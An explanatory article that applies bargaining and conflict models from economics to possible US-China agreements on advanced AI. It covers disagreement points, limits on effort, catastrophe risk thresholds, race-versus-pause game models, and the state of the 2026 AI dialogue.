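# Bargaining and conflict models of multilateral AI agreements

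## The basic model and what an AI agreement adds to it

Bargaining and conflict models are mathematical accounts of rivals who can either fight over something or agree on how to split it. Economists and political scientists use them to study wars, lawsuits and lobbying. In each, both sides first spend resources to become stronger and may then bargain, based on how they expect a fight to go. In a lawsuit, for example, both parties pay for lawyers and guess how the judge would rule, and an out-of-court settlement tends to reflect those guesses.

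The United States and China have begun to talk about the risks of advanced artificial intelligence while their companies compete to build it. An agreement to slow, test or cap that development would be a bargain between rivals who could each still go ahead alone. Conflict models describe bargains of this kind, although the people who built them were thinking of armies and land.

Bargaining and conflict models start from the puzzle of why rivals fight at all. Fighting destroys things, so if both sides can foresee roughly how a fight would end, they should both do better by splitting the prize along those lines in advance and keeping what the fight would have destroyed. Thomas Schelling, in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), treated conflict as a form of bargaining in which both sides lose if they fail to agree. James Fearon gave the puzzle its modern form in *Rationalist Explanations for War*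 (1995), along with three answers: rivals know things about their own strength that they have reason to hide or exaggerate, they cannot trust each other to keep a deal later, or they are fighting over something they cannot divide. The economist Jack Hirshleifer asked how much people will spend on taking and defending things rather than producing them. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2007), in *Economics of Conflict*, credit him and Herschel Grossman with leading the effort to bring the subject into economics.

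For AI, the counterpart of fighting is usually a race, in which each party develops AI without agreed limits. If a race wastes resources and makes accidents more likely, the parties should also be able to find an agreement they all prefer to racing.

### The model in three stages

The economist Stergios Skaperdas (2006), in *Bargaining Versus Fighting*, put these strands into one framework. Two sides, A and B, compete for a prize, and they move in a fixed order:

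1. A and B each choose, at the same time, how much costly effort to put into winning. In a war this means arms; in a lawsuit, legal fees.
2. Each side decides whether to fight or to talk. If either one chooses to fight, they fight.
3. If both choose to talk, they bargain over how to divide the prize.

The order matters because both sides have already spent their effort before talks begin and cannot get it back. That effort raises a side's chance of winning a fight and improves its position in talks even if no fight occurs. Each side judges any offer against the payoff it expects from fighting, and these two expected payoffs form the disagreement point.

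To get from effort to chances of winning, the model needs a conflict technology, a rule that turns the one into the other. Garfinkel and Skaperdas liken it to a production function, the economist's rule for how inputs become output, except that here each party's input works against the other's. Its formula is called a contest success function, and the most common one in its simplest form is a ratio:

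p = eA / (eA + eB)

Here p is A's chance of winning, and eA and eB are the two efforts. If A spends 30 and B spends 20, A wins with probability 30/50, or 0.6. Only the ratio counts: 300 against 200 gives the same odds as 30 against 20, at ten times the expense. (In the general version each effort carries an exponent, called decisiveness, which sets how much a small lead is worth. Here it is 1.)

### The bargaining range

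Suppose the prize is worth T, and a side that fights and loses bears a further cost C on top of losing the prize. If A fights, it expects pT from the prize, less (1 − p)C for the risk of defeat. If it settles for a share β, it gets βT for certain. A has paid for its effort in either case, so effort drops out of the comparison. A therefore accepts any share that satisfies

β ≥ p − (1 − p)C/T

and B accepts on the same terms, with its own chance of winning in place of p. As an illustration, let the prize be worth 100, let A's chance be 0.6, and let the loser's cost be 20. A's minimum is 60 − 0.4 × 20 = 52. B's minimum is 40 − 0.6 × 20 = 28, which leaves at most 72 for A. Any split that gives A between 52 and 72 is better for both than a fight. That interval is the bargaining range.

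It is 20 wide because one side or the other is bound to lose a fight, so a settlement always saves the loser's 20. A costlier fight widens it, and Skaperdas suggests that the severity of nuclear war has helped to prevent one for this reason. But the extra room need not help both sides equally. If B's cost of losing rises to 60 while A's stays at 20, B's minimum falls from 28 to 4 and A can now hold out for as much as 96. The side with more to fear from a fight has the weaker hand in the talks. (Where in the range the two end up depends on a division rule, the norm by which they split what is contested, and the rule they expect also affects how much they spend beforehand.)

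Besides the cost of fighting, Skaperdas gives risk aversion as a reason for settling. A fight is a gamble, and someone who dislikes gambles will accept less than the average winnings to avoid it. Suppose, for illustration, that fighting costs nothing extra, that neither side has other wealth, and that each values money by its square root. A would then accept 36 for certain in place of a 60 per cent chance of 100, and B would accept 16 in place of its 40 per cent chance, so both would accept any split that gives A between 36 and 84. Diminishing returns have a similar effect. When the prize is something like farmland, the winner of a fight ends up with more than it can use well and the loser with too little. Complementarities are another reason to settle. The contested good is worth more in combination with goods that nobody contests, so the two sides can gain further by trading after they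 divide it. Skaperdas remarks that with so many reasons to settle one would expect little fighting, yet rich countries fought two world wars.

His list of what goes wrong includes Fearon's problems of hidden strength and indivisible prizes, but he puts most weight on a less familiar one. A war can settle a contest for good, whereas an armed peace requires military spending in every period. Rivals who care enough about the future may therefore prefer to fight now, even though they know each other's strength.

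### What the pieces stand for in AI

Skaperdas wrote about arms, and briefly about litigation and lobbying, but not about AI. The mapping to AI that follows is therefore an interpretation, and each part of it fits imperfectly.

The parties are states, above all the United States and China. Skaperdas treats each side as a single actor with one set of aims, and says he leaves out internal politics. That omission is larger than usual in AI, because governments negotiate while companies do most of the building. Gulf News' *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs* describes Alibaba training its next flagship model on its own chips and DeepSeek reportedly using Huawei's. A government that signs a limit has to impose it on firms like these, and may not want to. President Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of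 AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. (SI stands for "super intelligence", his administration's preferred name for AI.) Developers that bargain directly with each other can be parties themselves, but they lack a state's power to make law.

The prize is a lead in AI and the benefits that come with it, including income, military advantage and influence over how others use the technology. The simple version of the model assumes that the prize has a fixed size and that the parties can divide it in any proportion. With AI, the parties create the prize as they compete, so its size can change. They also don't compete over some of the benefits, since a drug designed in one country, for example, can treat patients in the other.

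It is also unclear whether a lead can be divided without losing much of its value. If half a lead is worth much less than half of the whole, Skaperdas's argument for settling becomes an argument for fighting. He calls this case increasing returns, and an indivisible prize is its extreme. In the example above, A and B together demand at least 52 + 28 = 80, so if sharing shrinks the prize from 100 to 70, no division can satisfy them both. The usual remedy is for one side to pay the other, and Skaperdas quotes Fearon's point that the United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia. The leader in AI could conceivably compensate the laggard for staying behind, with cash or access to its models, but it is harder to imagine a price at which a great power would accept permanent military inferiority.

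In the AI case, effort is computing power, skilled people and research. The model treats effort as pure expense, which fits arms better than AI. Resources that go into arms are lost to everything else, but a data centre earns money from customers whether or not its owner is ahead, so a limit on AI effort gives up revenue that a limit on arms does not. The model also lets each side choose only its own effort, whereas the United States acts on China's directly through export controls. Gulf News noted that, after the most recent round, these restrictions had reportedly slowed the development of some Chinese models.

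Finally, fighting in the model corresponds to racing in AI development. Either side can bring about a race alone, just as either can start a war, but settling takes both. However, war in the model begins at a definite moment, when at least one side chooses it over talks, while an AI race is already under way and continues during the talks. Also, only the loser bears C, the extra cost of fighting, whereas a disaster caused by badly controlled AI could harm the winner too. An armed or cyber attack is separate from racing, though the same rivalry may lead to both.

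### Deals over the prize and deals over effort

The largest mismatch is in what the deal covers. In Skaperdas's model, the parties agree only on how to divide the prize. They cannot agree to limit how much they arm, because he assumes that nobody could enforce such a contract, so they settle fully armed. He states explicitly that this is worse for both than the best outcome they could imagine, which is dividing the prize without arming first.

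An AI safety agreement is a deal over effort, which he rules out. It might cap the computing power used to train a model, impose a pause, or ban some line of research. A deal over the prize might instead share revenue, give the other side access to the leading models, or guarantee it some say in how the leader uses them. A treaty could contain both kinds of deal, but they work differently, as the running example shows. The figures are again illustrative, with a prize of 100 and a loser's cost of 20.

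| Situation | Effort of A and B | A's chance of winning | Splits both accept (A's share) | Total effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | 30 and 20 | 0.60 | 52 to 72 | 50 |
| Both halve their effort | 15 and 10 | 0.60 | 52 to 72 | 25 |
| Both accept a cap of 20 | 20 and 20 | 0.50 | 40 to 60 | 40 |
| Both promise to halve, B does not | 15 and 20 | 0.43 | 31 to 51 | 35 |

Halving both efforts appears to leave both sides better off, because it saves them 25 in total without changing the odds or the bargaining range. No deal over the prize can achieve this saving, because the two sides have already spent the effort by the time they divide the prize.

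A common cap of 20 seems just as fair, but A should refuse it because A saves only 10 in effort while both ends of its range drop by 12. B gives up nothing and gains 12. Limits on effort change each side's bargaining strength, and so also shift how the prize is divided. The leader and the laggard will disagree about which limit is neutral, because proportional cuts preserve the leader's advantage and equal ceilings erase it. They would argue about safety, but the dispute would be over their shares of the prize.

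Skaperdas rules such contracts out because of the incentive shown in the last row of the table. Suppose both sides promise to halve their effort, but B goes back to 20. The extra 10 in effort raises B's minimum in the next round of bargaining from 28 to about 49, once A knows what has happened. A has a similar incentive to cheat. A limit on effort is a promise about future conduct, and each party gains by breaking it if the other keeps it. A deal over effort therefore depends on verification, which is hardly needed for a one-off split of a visible prize because, at least in the simple model, the split can be carried out on the spot.

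These numbers understate the value of an AI agreement in one way and overstate it in another. They leave out catastrophe risk, the chance that AI development ends in a disaster that harms all parties whoever leads, even though reducing that risk is the main reason anyone proposes limits on effort. They also count every unit of effort saved as a gain, although much AI effort produces things people want. Whether the numbers are too low or too high overall depends on how dangerous one thinks additional effort is, which the conflict model does not address.

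### Where the US-China talks stand

The two governments have so far agreed to neither kind of deal. They held the first official AI dialogue in the current series in September 2026, during the regular US-China trade consultations, China's commerce ministry confirmed (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). A Trump-Xi summit in Washington followed within days. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement, though US officials had announced plans for an incident line beforehand. The White House then said that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November, Axios reported (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

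In a speech on 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the talks on the American side, said he expected the two sides to exchange good practice for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said they had agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. Sharing this information might lower the risk of an accident or a misread signal and build habits that a later agreement could use, but it obliges neither side to build less. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

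From the start, the AI consultations excluded export controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, the most obvious way to influence effort. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said in September that these controls were not on the agenda, according to Caixin's *贝森特称美方提议建立中美AI安全通报机制 将提请峰会考虑* (2026). The omission is significant for bargaining because chips are the one input to effort that the United States can withhold from China, and so what it would most likely trade for Chinese restraint.

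The two sides had scheduled their exchange for November 27, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese report published during preparations. As of early December, no public account of the session or its results has turned up. It may have taken place quietly or been postponed.

Trump and Xi did reach one understanding in November, when they met separately in Shenzhen on the 19th. Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. In the same interview, he said that the agreement had "nothing to do with competition" and that American labs needed to keep their lead, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The agreement governs how AI is used but doesn't limit the effort that goes into AI or the share of the benefits that either side can claim, which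 may be why it was easy to reach. VOA did not find it in any written statement from the talks, and neither government has explained how it would work or how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

The contest over effort has meanwhile intensified. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in overseas data centres. On 4 December a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman warned against a "technological iron curtain", and Beijing has proposed its own export controls on some Chinese AI tools. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

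## What each side gets if the talks fail

In an AI agreement, the disagreement point is what Washington and Beijing would each expect from a race, including the chance that it ends in disaster for both. The race takes the place of the war in Skaperdas's model. The disagreement point determines whether any deal is possible and affects which side does better in it.

### From the disagreement point to a split

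Suppose A and B compete for a prize worth 100, and A would win a race with a chance of 0.6. The loser gets nothing. Both sides put the catastrophe risk of a race at 10 per cent, and a catastrophe would leave both with nothing. A then expects 0.9 × 60 = 54 from a race, and B expects 0.9 × 40 = 36. A deal that removes the risk would let them share the full 100, which is 10 more than the 90 they expect between them without it. (The figures here and in the examples below are illustrations, not estimates.)

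In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed the standard rule for sharing such a surplus. His bargaining solution is the split that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over their disagreement payoffs. He derived it from a few conditions, including that the parties divide the whole surplus and that parties in identical positions get identical shares. If the parties can transfer value freely and are indifferent to risk, each side gets its disagreement payoff plus half the surplus, so A gets 54 + 5 = 59 and B gets 36 + 5 = 41. A's share equals 50 plus half the difference between the two disagreement payoffs, so A gains as much from lowering B's disagreement payoff as from raising its own by the same amount.

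Equal division of the surplus is a benchmark for equally patient and skilled negotiators. Real negotiators may get more or less than half, but a good fallback gives a party an advantage under almost any rule for dividing the surplus that accounts for fallbacks.

This formula uses what each party gets if the talks fail, which is easy to confuse with the status quo, meaning what it gets while they continue. The United States and China are already racing, but they have also set up a dialogue and announced a channel for reporting incidents. If the talks collapsed, they might lose both and impose further export controls on each other, which would leave them worse off than they are now. A government that is happy with the status quo can comfortably drag out the talks, but it may still have a lot to lose if they fail.

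A party's best outside option is different again, because the party has to leave the talks to take it. Suppose B could get 38 from a pact with its own allies. In the usual models of back-and-forth bargaining, B's share stays at 41, because B does better by staying and A knows it. If the pact were worth 45, A would have to match it but would have no reason to offer more. A disagreement payoff, by contrast, affects the deal even when it is lower than the share on offer. If B's disagreement payoff rose from 36 to 38, its share would rise from 41 to 42.

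Finally, a party could sign a deal and then cheat. Suppose that once A has slowed down, B could race in secret and win with a probability of 0.8. At a 10 per cent risk, that is worth 72 to B, much more than either the race or the deal. B can't use the 72 as a threat in the talks, because it only becomes available if A signs and complies. But it matters when B later decides whether to keep its word, so a deal that is better than disagreement for both sides can still fail.

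### The more worried side concedes

If both sides put the risk at 40 per cent instead of 10, their disagreement payoffs fall to 36 and 24, so a deal is worth 40 more than a race rather than 10. The split moves from 59/41 to 56/44. The leader loses some of its advantage because a lead is worth less when the race is more likely to leave the winner with nothing.

Much larger shifts occur when the two sides disagree about the danger.

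| A's estimate of the risk | B's estimate of the risk | Disagreement payoffs (A, B) | Split (A/B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 54, 36 | 59/41 |
| 40% | 40% | 36, 24 | 56/44 |
| 40% | 10% | 36, 36 | 50/50 |
| 10% | 40% | 54, 24 | 65/35 |

In the third row, A is still more likely to win, but because it is worried, it expects no more from a race than B does and so cannot demand more in a deal. In the last row, B, which is behind, is the worried one, and A gets nearly two thirds.

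The table understates the effect, because it treats a catastrophe as no worse than losing. Suppose a catastrophe costs each side a further 100. A, which puts the chance of catastrophe at 40 per cent, then expects −4 from a race, while B, which puts it at 10 per cent, expects 26. Under an agreement, A now gets only 35 and B gets 65. The worse the catastrophe would be, the smaller the share that goes to the side that thinks it more likely.

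This gives each government a reason to understate its worry. If A believes the risk is 40 per cent but can pass for a government that believes 10, it gets 59 instead of 50. Official dismissals of AI risk are therefore weak evidence of what a government thinks. A could also try to frighten B. If it persuades B that the risk is 40 per cent, its share rises from 50 to 56. A would gain more by hiding its own fear, but persuading B has the advantage that both sides then know the true risk, provided the 40 per cent figure is correct. However, B knows that A benefits when B is alarmed, and may discount A's evidence for that reason.

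Bluffing can also destroy a deal that both sides want. Suppose that monitoring and lost revenue make the deal cost 15, so that it leaves 85 to share. Two governments that both believe in a 40 per cent risk expect only 60 between them from a race and should sign. If both pretend to believe in 10 per cent, their stated expectations add up to 90, and no split of 85 can satisfy the claims they have made. (Hidden strength causes a similar problem.)

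### How bad a catastrophe has to be

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) asked when self-interest would lead a state to choose restraint in developing artificial superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds humans in virtually all economically relevant work. The paper is a preprint and has not been peer reviewed. Two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it is safe.

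Two states each choose to race or to pause. Four variables describe their situation:

- the capability gap between the frontrunner and the laggard, Δ;
- the winner's advantage, W, which runs from 0 (the loser does as well as the winner) to 1 (the loser gets nothing);
- the cost of losing control of the technology, C, measured against the value of winning safely, which is 1;
- technological uncertainty, σ, which makes the outcome less dependent on the gap.

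If both states make the same choice, the frontrunner wins with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ))

A state that races while its rival pauses gains speed and improves its odds. At parity, with σ at 0.1, its chance of winning rises from 0.5 to 0.82, but winning carries a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe. The 15 per cent figure is a judgement that Roussel and colleagues based on surveys of researchers' opinions, and they acknowledge that the surveys are themselves quite uncertain. Median forecasts of human extinction are often around 5 per cent, but in one large set of surveys between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance to comparably bad outcomes.

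For each state, the model gives two thresholds for C. Above the lower one, a state prefers to pause as long as its rival pauses too. Above the higher one, it pauses even if the rival races. Comparing the two states' thresholds produces four situations. In "Preemption" both race. In "Trust" each pauses if it expects the other to pause, and races otherwise. In "Safe Harmony" both pause. In "Subversion" the frontrunner pauses because it is likely to win anyway and does not want to risk a catastrophe, while the laggard races because cutting corners is its best chance of catching up.

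Their formulas make it possible to work out where the thresholds lie when the two states are level:

| Assumptions, at parity | Pause if the rival pauses | Pause even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all (W = 1), σ = 0.1 | C above 1.6 | C above 8.9 |
| Same, but more uncertainty (σ = 0.2) | C above 0.8 | C above 2.2 |
| Same as the first row, but W = 0.7 | C above 0.8 | C above 5.9 |
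| Same as the first row, but a 5% risk from racing | C above 2.9 | C above 5.2 |

On the first set of assumptions, a mutual pause is stable once losing control is at least 1.6 times as bad as winning safely is good. That threshold is low for anyone who takes extinction seriously. But a mutual race is also stable until C reaches 8.9, and the model doesn't determine which of the two outcomes occurs.

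A smaller winner's advantage makes a pause easier to sustain. In Roussel and colleagues' formula, σ reduces decisiveness. They describe it as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in the formula one of the two states always wins. Their result about uncertainty is better read as showing that states find it easier to pause when cutting corners gains them little.

A "pause" is also weaker here than in a treaty. When both states pause, they still build superintelligence, but carefully. One of them wins the prize, with the same odds as in a mutual race and no risk. A moratorium that stopped development would postpone the prize, perhaps for decades, and the thresholds would be higher if the model counted that loss.

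The states in the model also cannot pay each other, which matters a great deal in Subversion. With Δ = 0.2, σ = 0.1, W = 1 and C = 2, the frontrunner would have a 0.88 chance of winning if both paused. The laggard gets about 0.12 from pausing and 0.21 from racing, so it races, and the frontrunner's expected payoff drops from 0.88 to 0.51. A payment of between 0.09 and 0.37 from the frontrunner to the laggard would make a mutual pause better for both. Allowing payments therefore creates a bargaining range where agreement looks hopeless in the model, provided the laggard does not take the money and race anyway.

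Roussel and colleagues argue that governments' perception of C is rising. They cite open letters from researchers, the 2023 international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, the safety institutes that governments founded afterwards, and polls such as one by Reuters and Ipsos in which 61 per cent of Americans said AI posed risks to humanity. This shows that concern has spread, but the poll answers are little help in predicting how a government would weigh catastrophe against defeat. The model also gives both states the same C. If concern rises in one country but not the other, the worried side may end up with a worse deal, as in the table of splits above. Roussel and colleagues leave differences in belief to future work.

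### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

Many people who favour racing think that AI puts states in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by racing whatever the other does, but both do better if neither races than if both do. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) call this a central tenet of the case for racing and reject it. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly human-level abilities in all areas.) If states do face a prisoner's dilemma, the talks have a serious problem, because any state that expected its rival to keep a promise of restraint would want to break its own.

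Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the game is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers restraint if the other is restrained and races only for fear that the other will. They give each side 10 if neither races and 1 if both do. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state does better to hold back if it believes the chance that the other side will hold back is above one in nine. They conclude that even quite poor verification could be good enough.

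Katzke and Futerman defend these payoffs by arguing that a race to superintelligence becomes more dangerous as the case for it gets stronger. The case for racing assumes that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states understand this. If so, they argue, a rival has a strong reason to stop the project before it is finished, by attacking data centres if necessary. They add that a technology powerful enough to defeat a superpower could also destroy its owner if the owner lost control of it, and that whoever controlled it domestically would have the means to overthrow the government that paid for it.

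All this makes a mutual race unattractive, but that is also true in a prisoner's dilemma. The two camps disagree about what a state can expect if it races alone while its rival holds back. This is the state's best outcome in a prisoner's dilemma, but in Katzke and Futerman's table it is worth a fifth as much as mutual restraint.

Whether they are right about this depends on how dangerous a lone race is and how much a state wants to win. Let a safe victory be worth 100 and defeat 0. The game is a trust dilemma, or something safer still, if mutual restraint is worth more than a lone race. This gives the following minimum levels of catastrophe risk:

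| Value of mutual restraint | If catastrophe is as bad as defeat (0) | If catastrophe is much worse (−400) |
|---|---|---|
| 50: the state wants to win | 50% | 10% |
| 95: the state mainly wants to be safe | 5% | 1% |

Katzke and Futerman assume that states are defensive realists, which care above all about survival and have no interest in domination for its own sake. This puts states in the bottom row. Such a state gains almost nothing from winning if its rival has stopped, so even a small risk is too much. But Katzke and Futerman also quote Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who wanted democracies to use AI for "robust military superiority", as a reason for China and Russia to feel threatened. The quotation is also a reason to doubt that everyone in the race is after safety alone, and a state in the top row may well race at a risk of 5 or even 9 per cent.

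One example shows how a security-minded state could still end up racing. The United States thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it doesn't build, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will, and it considers a Chinese victory as bad as losing control. It therefore builds. But the 20 per cent is a guess about what China would do without an agreement. If a treaty could credibly lower that chance below 10 per cent, the United States would hold back, even with the same fears.

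A second premise concerns what restraint achieves when the rival races anyway. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models firms that can invest now or wait. If waiting doesn't lower a firm's chance of total loss, the firm might as well try to win. This creates what the paper calls a "suicide region", in which firms race even though they expect a net loss from it. In the model, racing stops being worthwhile if the winner has to share enough of the prize, so a deal over the prize can reduce the danger even without a limit on effort.

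In other settings, developing safely does protect the player who does it. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a repeated game in which each player builds up its own risk of disaster. In any single round, developing unsafely gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does, and two unsafe players do better than two safe ones. Over the whole race, though, each player gets 59 if both are always safe, and 68 times the chance of escaping disaster if both are always unsafe. Once the risk reaches about 13 per cent, both are better off being safe, although unsafe development still gives the higher payoff in each round. Much therefore depends on whether governments think about the next model or the whole race.

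According to Roussel and colleagues, a 2026 RAND model by Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon combines the two views. It includes both the returns states earn along the way and their beliefs about costs and timelines.

### When the rivals might slow down anyway

These are mostly games in which each side chooses once. Real developers watch each other and can change speed at any time. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that do this in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*. Each firm picks a development speed between zero and a maximum, while safety research advances at a fixed speed within that range. Whenever the better of the firms' AI models is ahead of what safety research can handle, both firms risk a disaster that permanently ends their profits. The firms can race all the time or "pace" themselves by advancing together at the speed of safety research. In September 2026, Amodei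 and then other heads of AI companies called for this kind of pacing.

Fudenberg and Koh find three cases. At low risk the firms race, and permanent pacing is not an equilibrium. At intermediate risk both racing and pacing are equilibria. At high risk pacing is still an equilibrium, but racing all the time is not. A leader would rather slow down for a while and be safe, even if its rival never slows down.

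In the intermediate case, whether firms race depends on what they expect their rivals to do. With one set of parameters, two firms that start level would each earn 0.40 per unit of current profit by pacing forever and about 0.345 by racing forever, so both prefer to pace. But if a firm with a small lead expects its rival to race whatever happens, it would get 0.345 by racing at once and only 0.340 by slowing down until the rival catches up, so it races, and the rival does too.

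In the low-risk case, by contrast, two firms that are level both earn more by racing than by pacing, which is why pacing breaks down. As long as each can see the other's progress immediately, they can sustain restraint whenever both prefer it to a race, so they are not caught in a prisoner's dilemma. But the firms in the model care only about profits, so they may accept a risk that is much too high for everyone else.

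Fudenberg and Koh write about firms but think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. If they do, the disagreement point is harder to specify than it would be if a race were certain, because in the intermediate case failed talks could lead to either a race or tacit restraint, depending on what each side expects of the other. A government that expects restraint anyway will concede little for a treaty, and may discover that it was wrong only after rejecting one.

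### When no settlement beats a race

In the examples of splitting the prize, a deal always left something extra to share. If victory lasts, there may be nothing extra, because the winner can then stop arming, while two sides at peace must keep arming. Garfinkel and Skaperdas modelled this in 2000.

To see how this works, suppose two equal sides compete for 100 in every period and have already bought their arms for today. A war would destroy 40 of today's 100, but from tomorrow the winner would hold the full 100 and need no arms. A settlement gives each side 50 today. In later periods it gives each side another 50, of which 25 goes on arms, so 25 is left. Let w be the weight of the future, meaning how much all later periods together count relative to today. Then each side expects:

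- from war: 30 + 50w
- from settlement: 50 + 25w

War is better if w is greater than 0.8. At w = 1, each side expects 80 from war, the disagreement point, for a total of 160. Together they expect only 150 from peace, so no settlement, equal or unequal, can give both sides 80.

McBride and Skaperdas (2005), in *Explaining Conflict in Low-Income Countries*, work this out for rivals who face each other indefinitely. They compare what war destroys once with what peace costs in every later period. If Y is the contested output, φ the share of it that survives a war, and rA and rB the two sides' arms, peace is possible only if

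(1 − φ)Y ≥ w(rA + rB)

In the example, this condition is 40 ≥ 50w, which again gives 0.8. War is more likely when arms are expensive, when war is less destructive, and when the sides are patient. The effect of patience is surprising, because in many other models it helps rivals cooperate. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, each player can punish the other for cheating, and this threat deters players more when they care more about the future. The threat doesn't work here because a side that has lost for good cannot punish anyone.

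In Fudenberg and Koh's model, patience favours restraint, or at least never works against it. McBride and Skaperdas assume that the winner of a race enjoys a safe monopoly, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's racing firms never eliminate each other. The longer these firms race, the further they get ahead of safety research, so a firm that cares about the future has more to fear. Whether far-sighted governments should be more or less inclined to make an AI agreement therefore depends on which model is more realistic.

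For AI, a lasting victory is a strong assumption. Katzke and Futerman point out that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive advantage only if it brought a sudden leap in military capability and could undermine nuclear deterrence. If progress were gradual, the others could keep up. Even a clear winner might have to go on spending to stay ahead. If it had to spend 25 in every later period, each side would expect 30 + 37.5w from war, and w would have to exceed 1.6 rather than 0.8 for war to pay. If it had to spend 50, war would never pay. War can still pay when its damage is permanent. In Skaperdas's version of the model, the winner gets only 60 out of 100 in every later period as well, yet war is the better choice if w exceeds about 1.33, because the two sides choose their own arms and at that threshold each spends 35 per period to keep the peace.

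McBride and Skaperdas later tested the argument in a laboratory, in *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future* (2014). Participants chose between a certain payoff from settling and a gamble on conflict, in which the loser was out for good. They didn't choose how much to arm. The experimenters varied the importance of the future by changing the probability that the game would continue for another round. As the theory predicts, people fought more when the game was likely to continue, especially compared with a game that was certain to end after one round. Preliminary slides from 2008, titled *Conflict and the Shadow of the Future*, list 72 participants, who earned $30 on average. The first two sessions had 24 participants and 12 matches each. The probability of continuation rose during one session and fell during the other, which helps to separate its effect from that of practice.

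In *The Dark Side of the Future*, Tingley also tested experimentally whether a greater chance of further play leads to less efficient outcomes, though in his game the problem comes from shifts in bargaining strength rather than from the cost of arms. McBride and Skaperdas's result shows that people respond to a lasting advantage when the rules guarantee one. Laboratory experiments can't show whether AI offers such an advantage, because that depends on the technology.

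McBride and Skaperdas also cite long wars as evidence from outside the laboratory. Civil wars since 1945 have lasted more than seven years on average, long enough that both sides should know each other's strength fairly well. The First World War went on for years after it was clear from the trench fighting that nobody would win quickly, and they suggest that the hope of eventual dominance kept it going. The length of these wars fits their theory, but the wars could also have continued because leaders feared losing office if they settled.

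A risk of catastrophe can make both sides prefer a settlement again. The simple example shows this if a race replaces the war and carries a risk of disaster that leaves both sides with nothing. At w = 1, a race without disaster is worth 80 to each side and a settlement 75, so both prefer the settlement if the risk is above 6.25 per cent. At w = 9, the values are 480 and 275, and the threshold rises to about 43 per cent. A government that cares a great deal about the distant future, and expects the winner to own it, would therefore accept a high risk of disaster. It would accept less risk if it thought disaster was worse than defeat. If it valued disaster at −480 instead of zero, the threshold at w = 9 would fall to 21 per cent.

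These thresholds assume that the settlement is safe. But the settlement in this model is an armed peace, which in AI means that both sides keep building up their computing power and research. If an armed peace carries a 5 per cent risk at w = 1, its value falls to about 71. A race with a 10 per cent risk is then worth more, at 72, so both sides race.

That is an argument for including limits on effort in the deal. The obstacle to peace in this model was the combined 50 that the two sides spend on arms in each later period, and an enforceable limit would reduce that spending directly. Leaving catastrophe risk aside, each side would have to cut its later spending from 25 to 20 when w = 1, and to about 2 when w = 9, for a settlement to be worth as much as a race.

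## Investing before the talks begin

Rivals who expect to settle still have a reason to build up first, because a better disagreement payoff brings a larger share of the deal. When both sides build up, their efforts largely cancel out, and they may reach the same split they would have reached without building anything, less the resources they spent. How much they waste depends on the division rule they expect to follow in the talks.

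### How the division rule sets effort

Skaperdas describes the rule with a single weight, g. Relative effort decides a fraction g of the split, and the two sides divide the rest equally:

A's share = g × eA / (eA + eB) + (1 − g) / 2

If g is 0, each side gets half whatever it has built. If g is 1, each side's share equals its chance of winning a fight. A's gain is its share of the prize T, less the effort it has paid for. The effort each side chooses then follows in four steps:

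1. One more unit of effort raises A's share by g × eB / (eA + eB)², which is worth T times as much to A.
2. A keeps adding effort until the last unit brings in exactly what it costs, so gT × eB / (eA + eB)² = 1.
3. B faces the same condition with the two efforts swapped. Both conditions can hold only if the efforts are equal. Calling this common effort e, the condition becomes gT / 4e = 1, so e = gT/4.
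4. Each side receives half the prize and has paid gT/4 for it, which leaves a gain of (2 − g)T/4.

For a prize of 100, this gives:

| Weight on relative effort (g) | Effort of each side | Share of each side | Gain of each side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.6 | 15 | 50 | 35 |
| 1 | 25 | 50 | 25 |

The split is the same in every row. At g = 1 the two sides together spend half the prize on establishing that they are equally strong. (The formula assumes a decisiveness of 1. At lower values, effort shrinks in proportion.)

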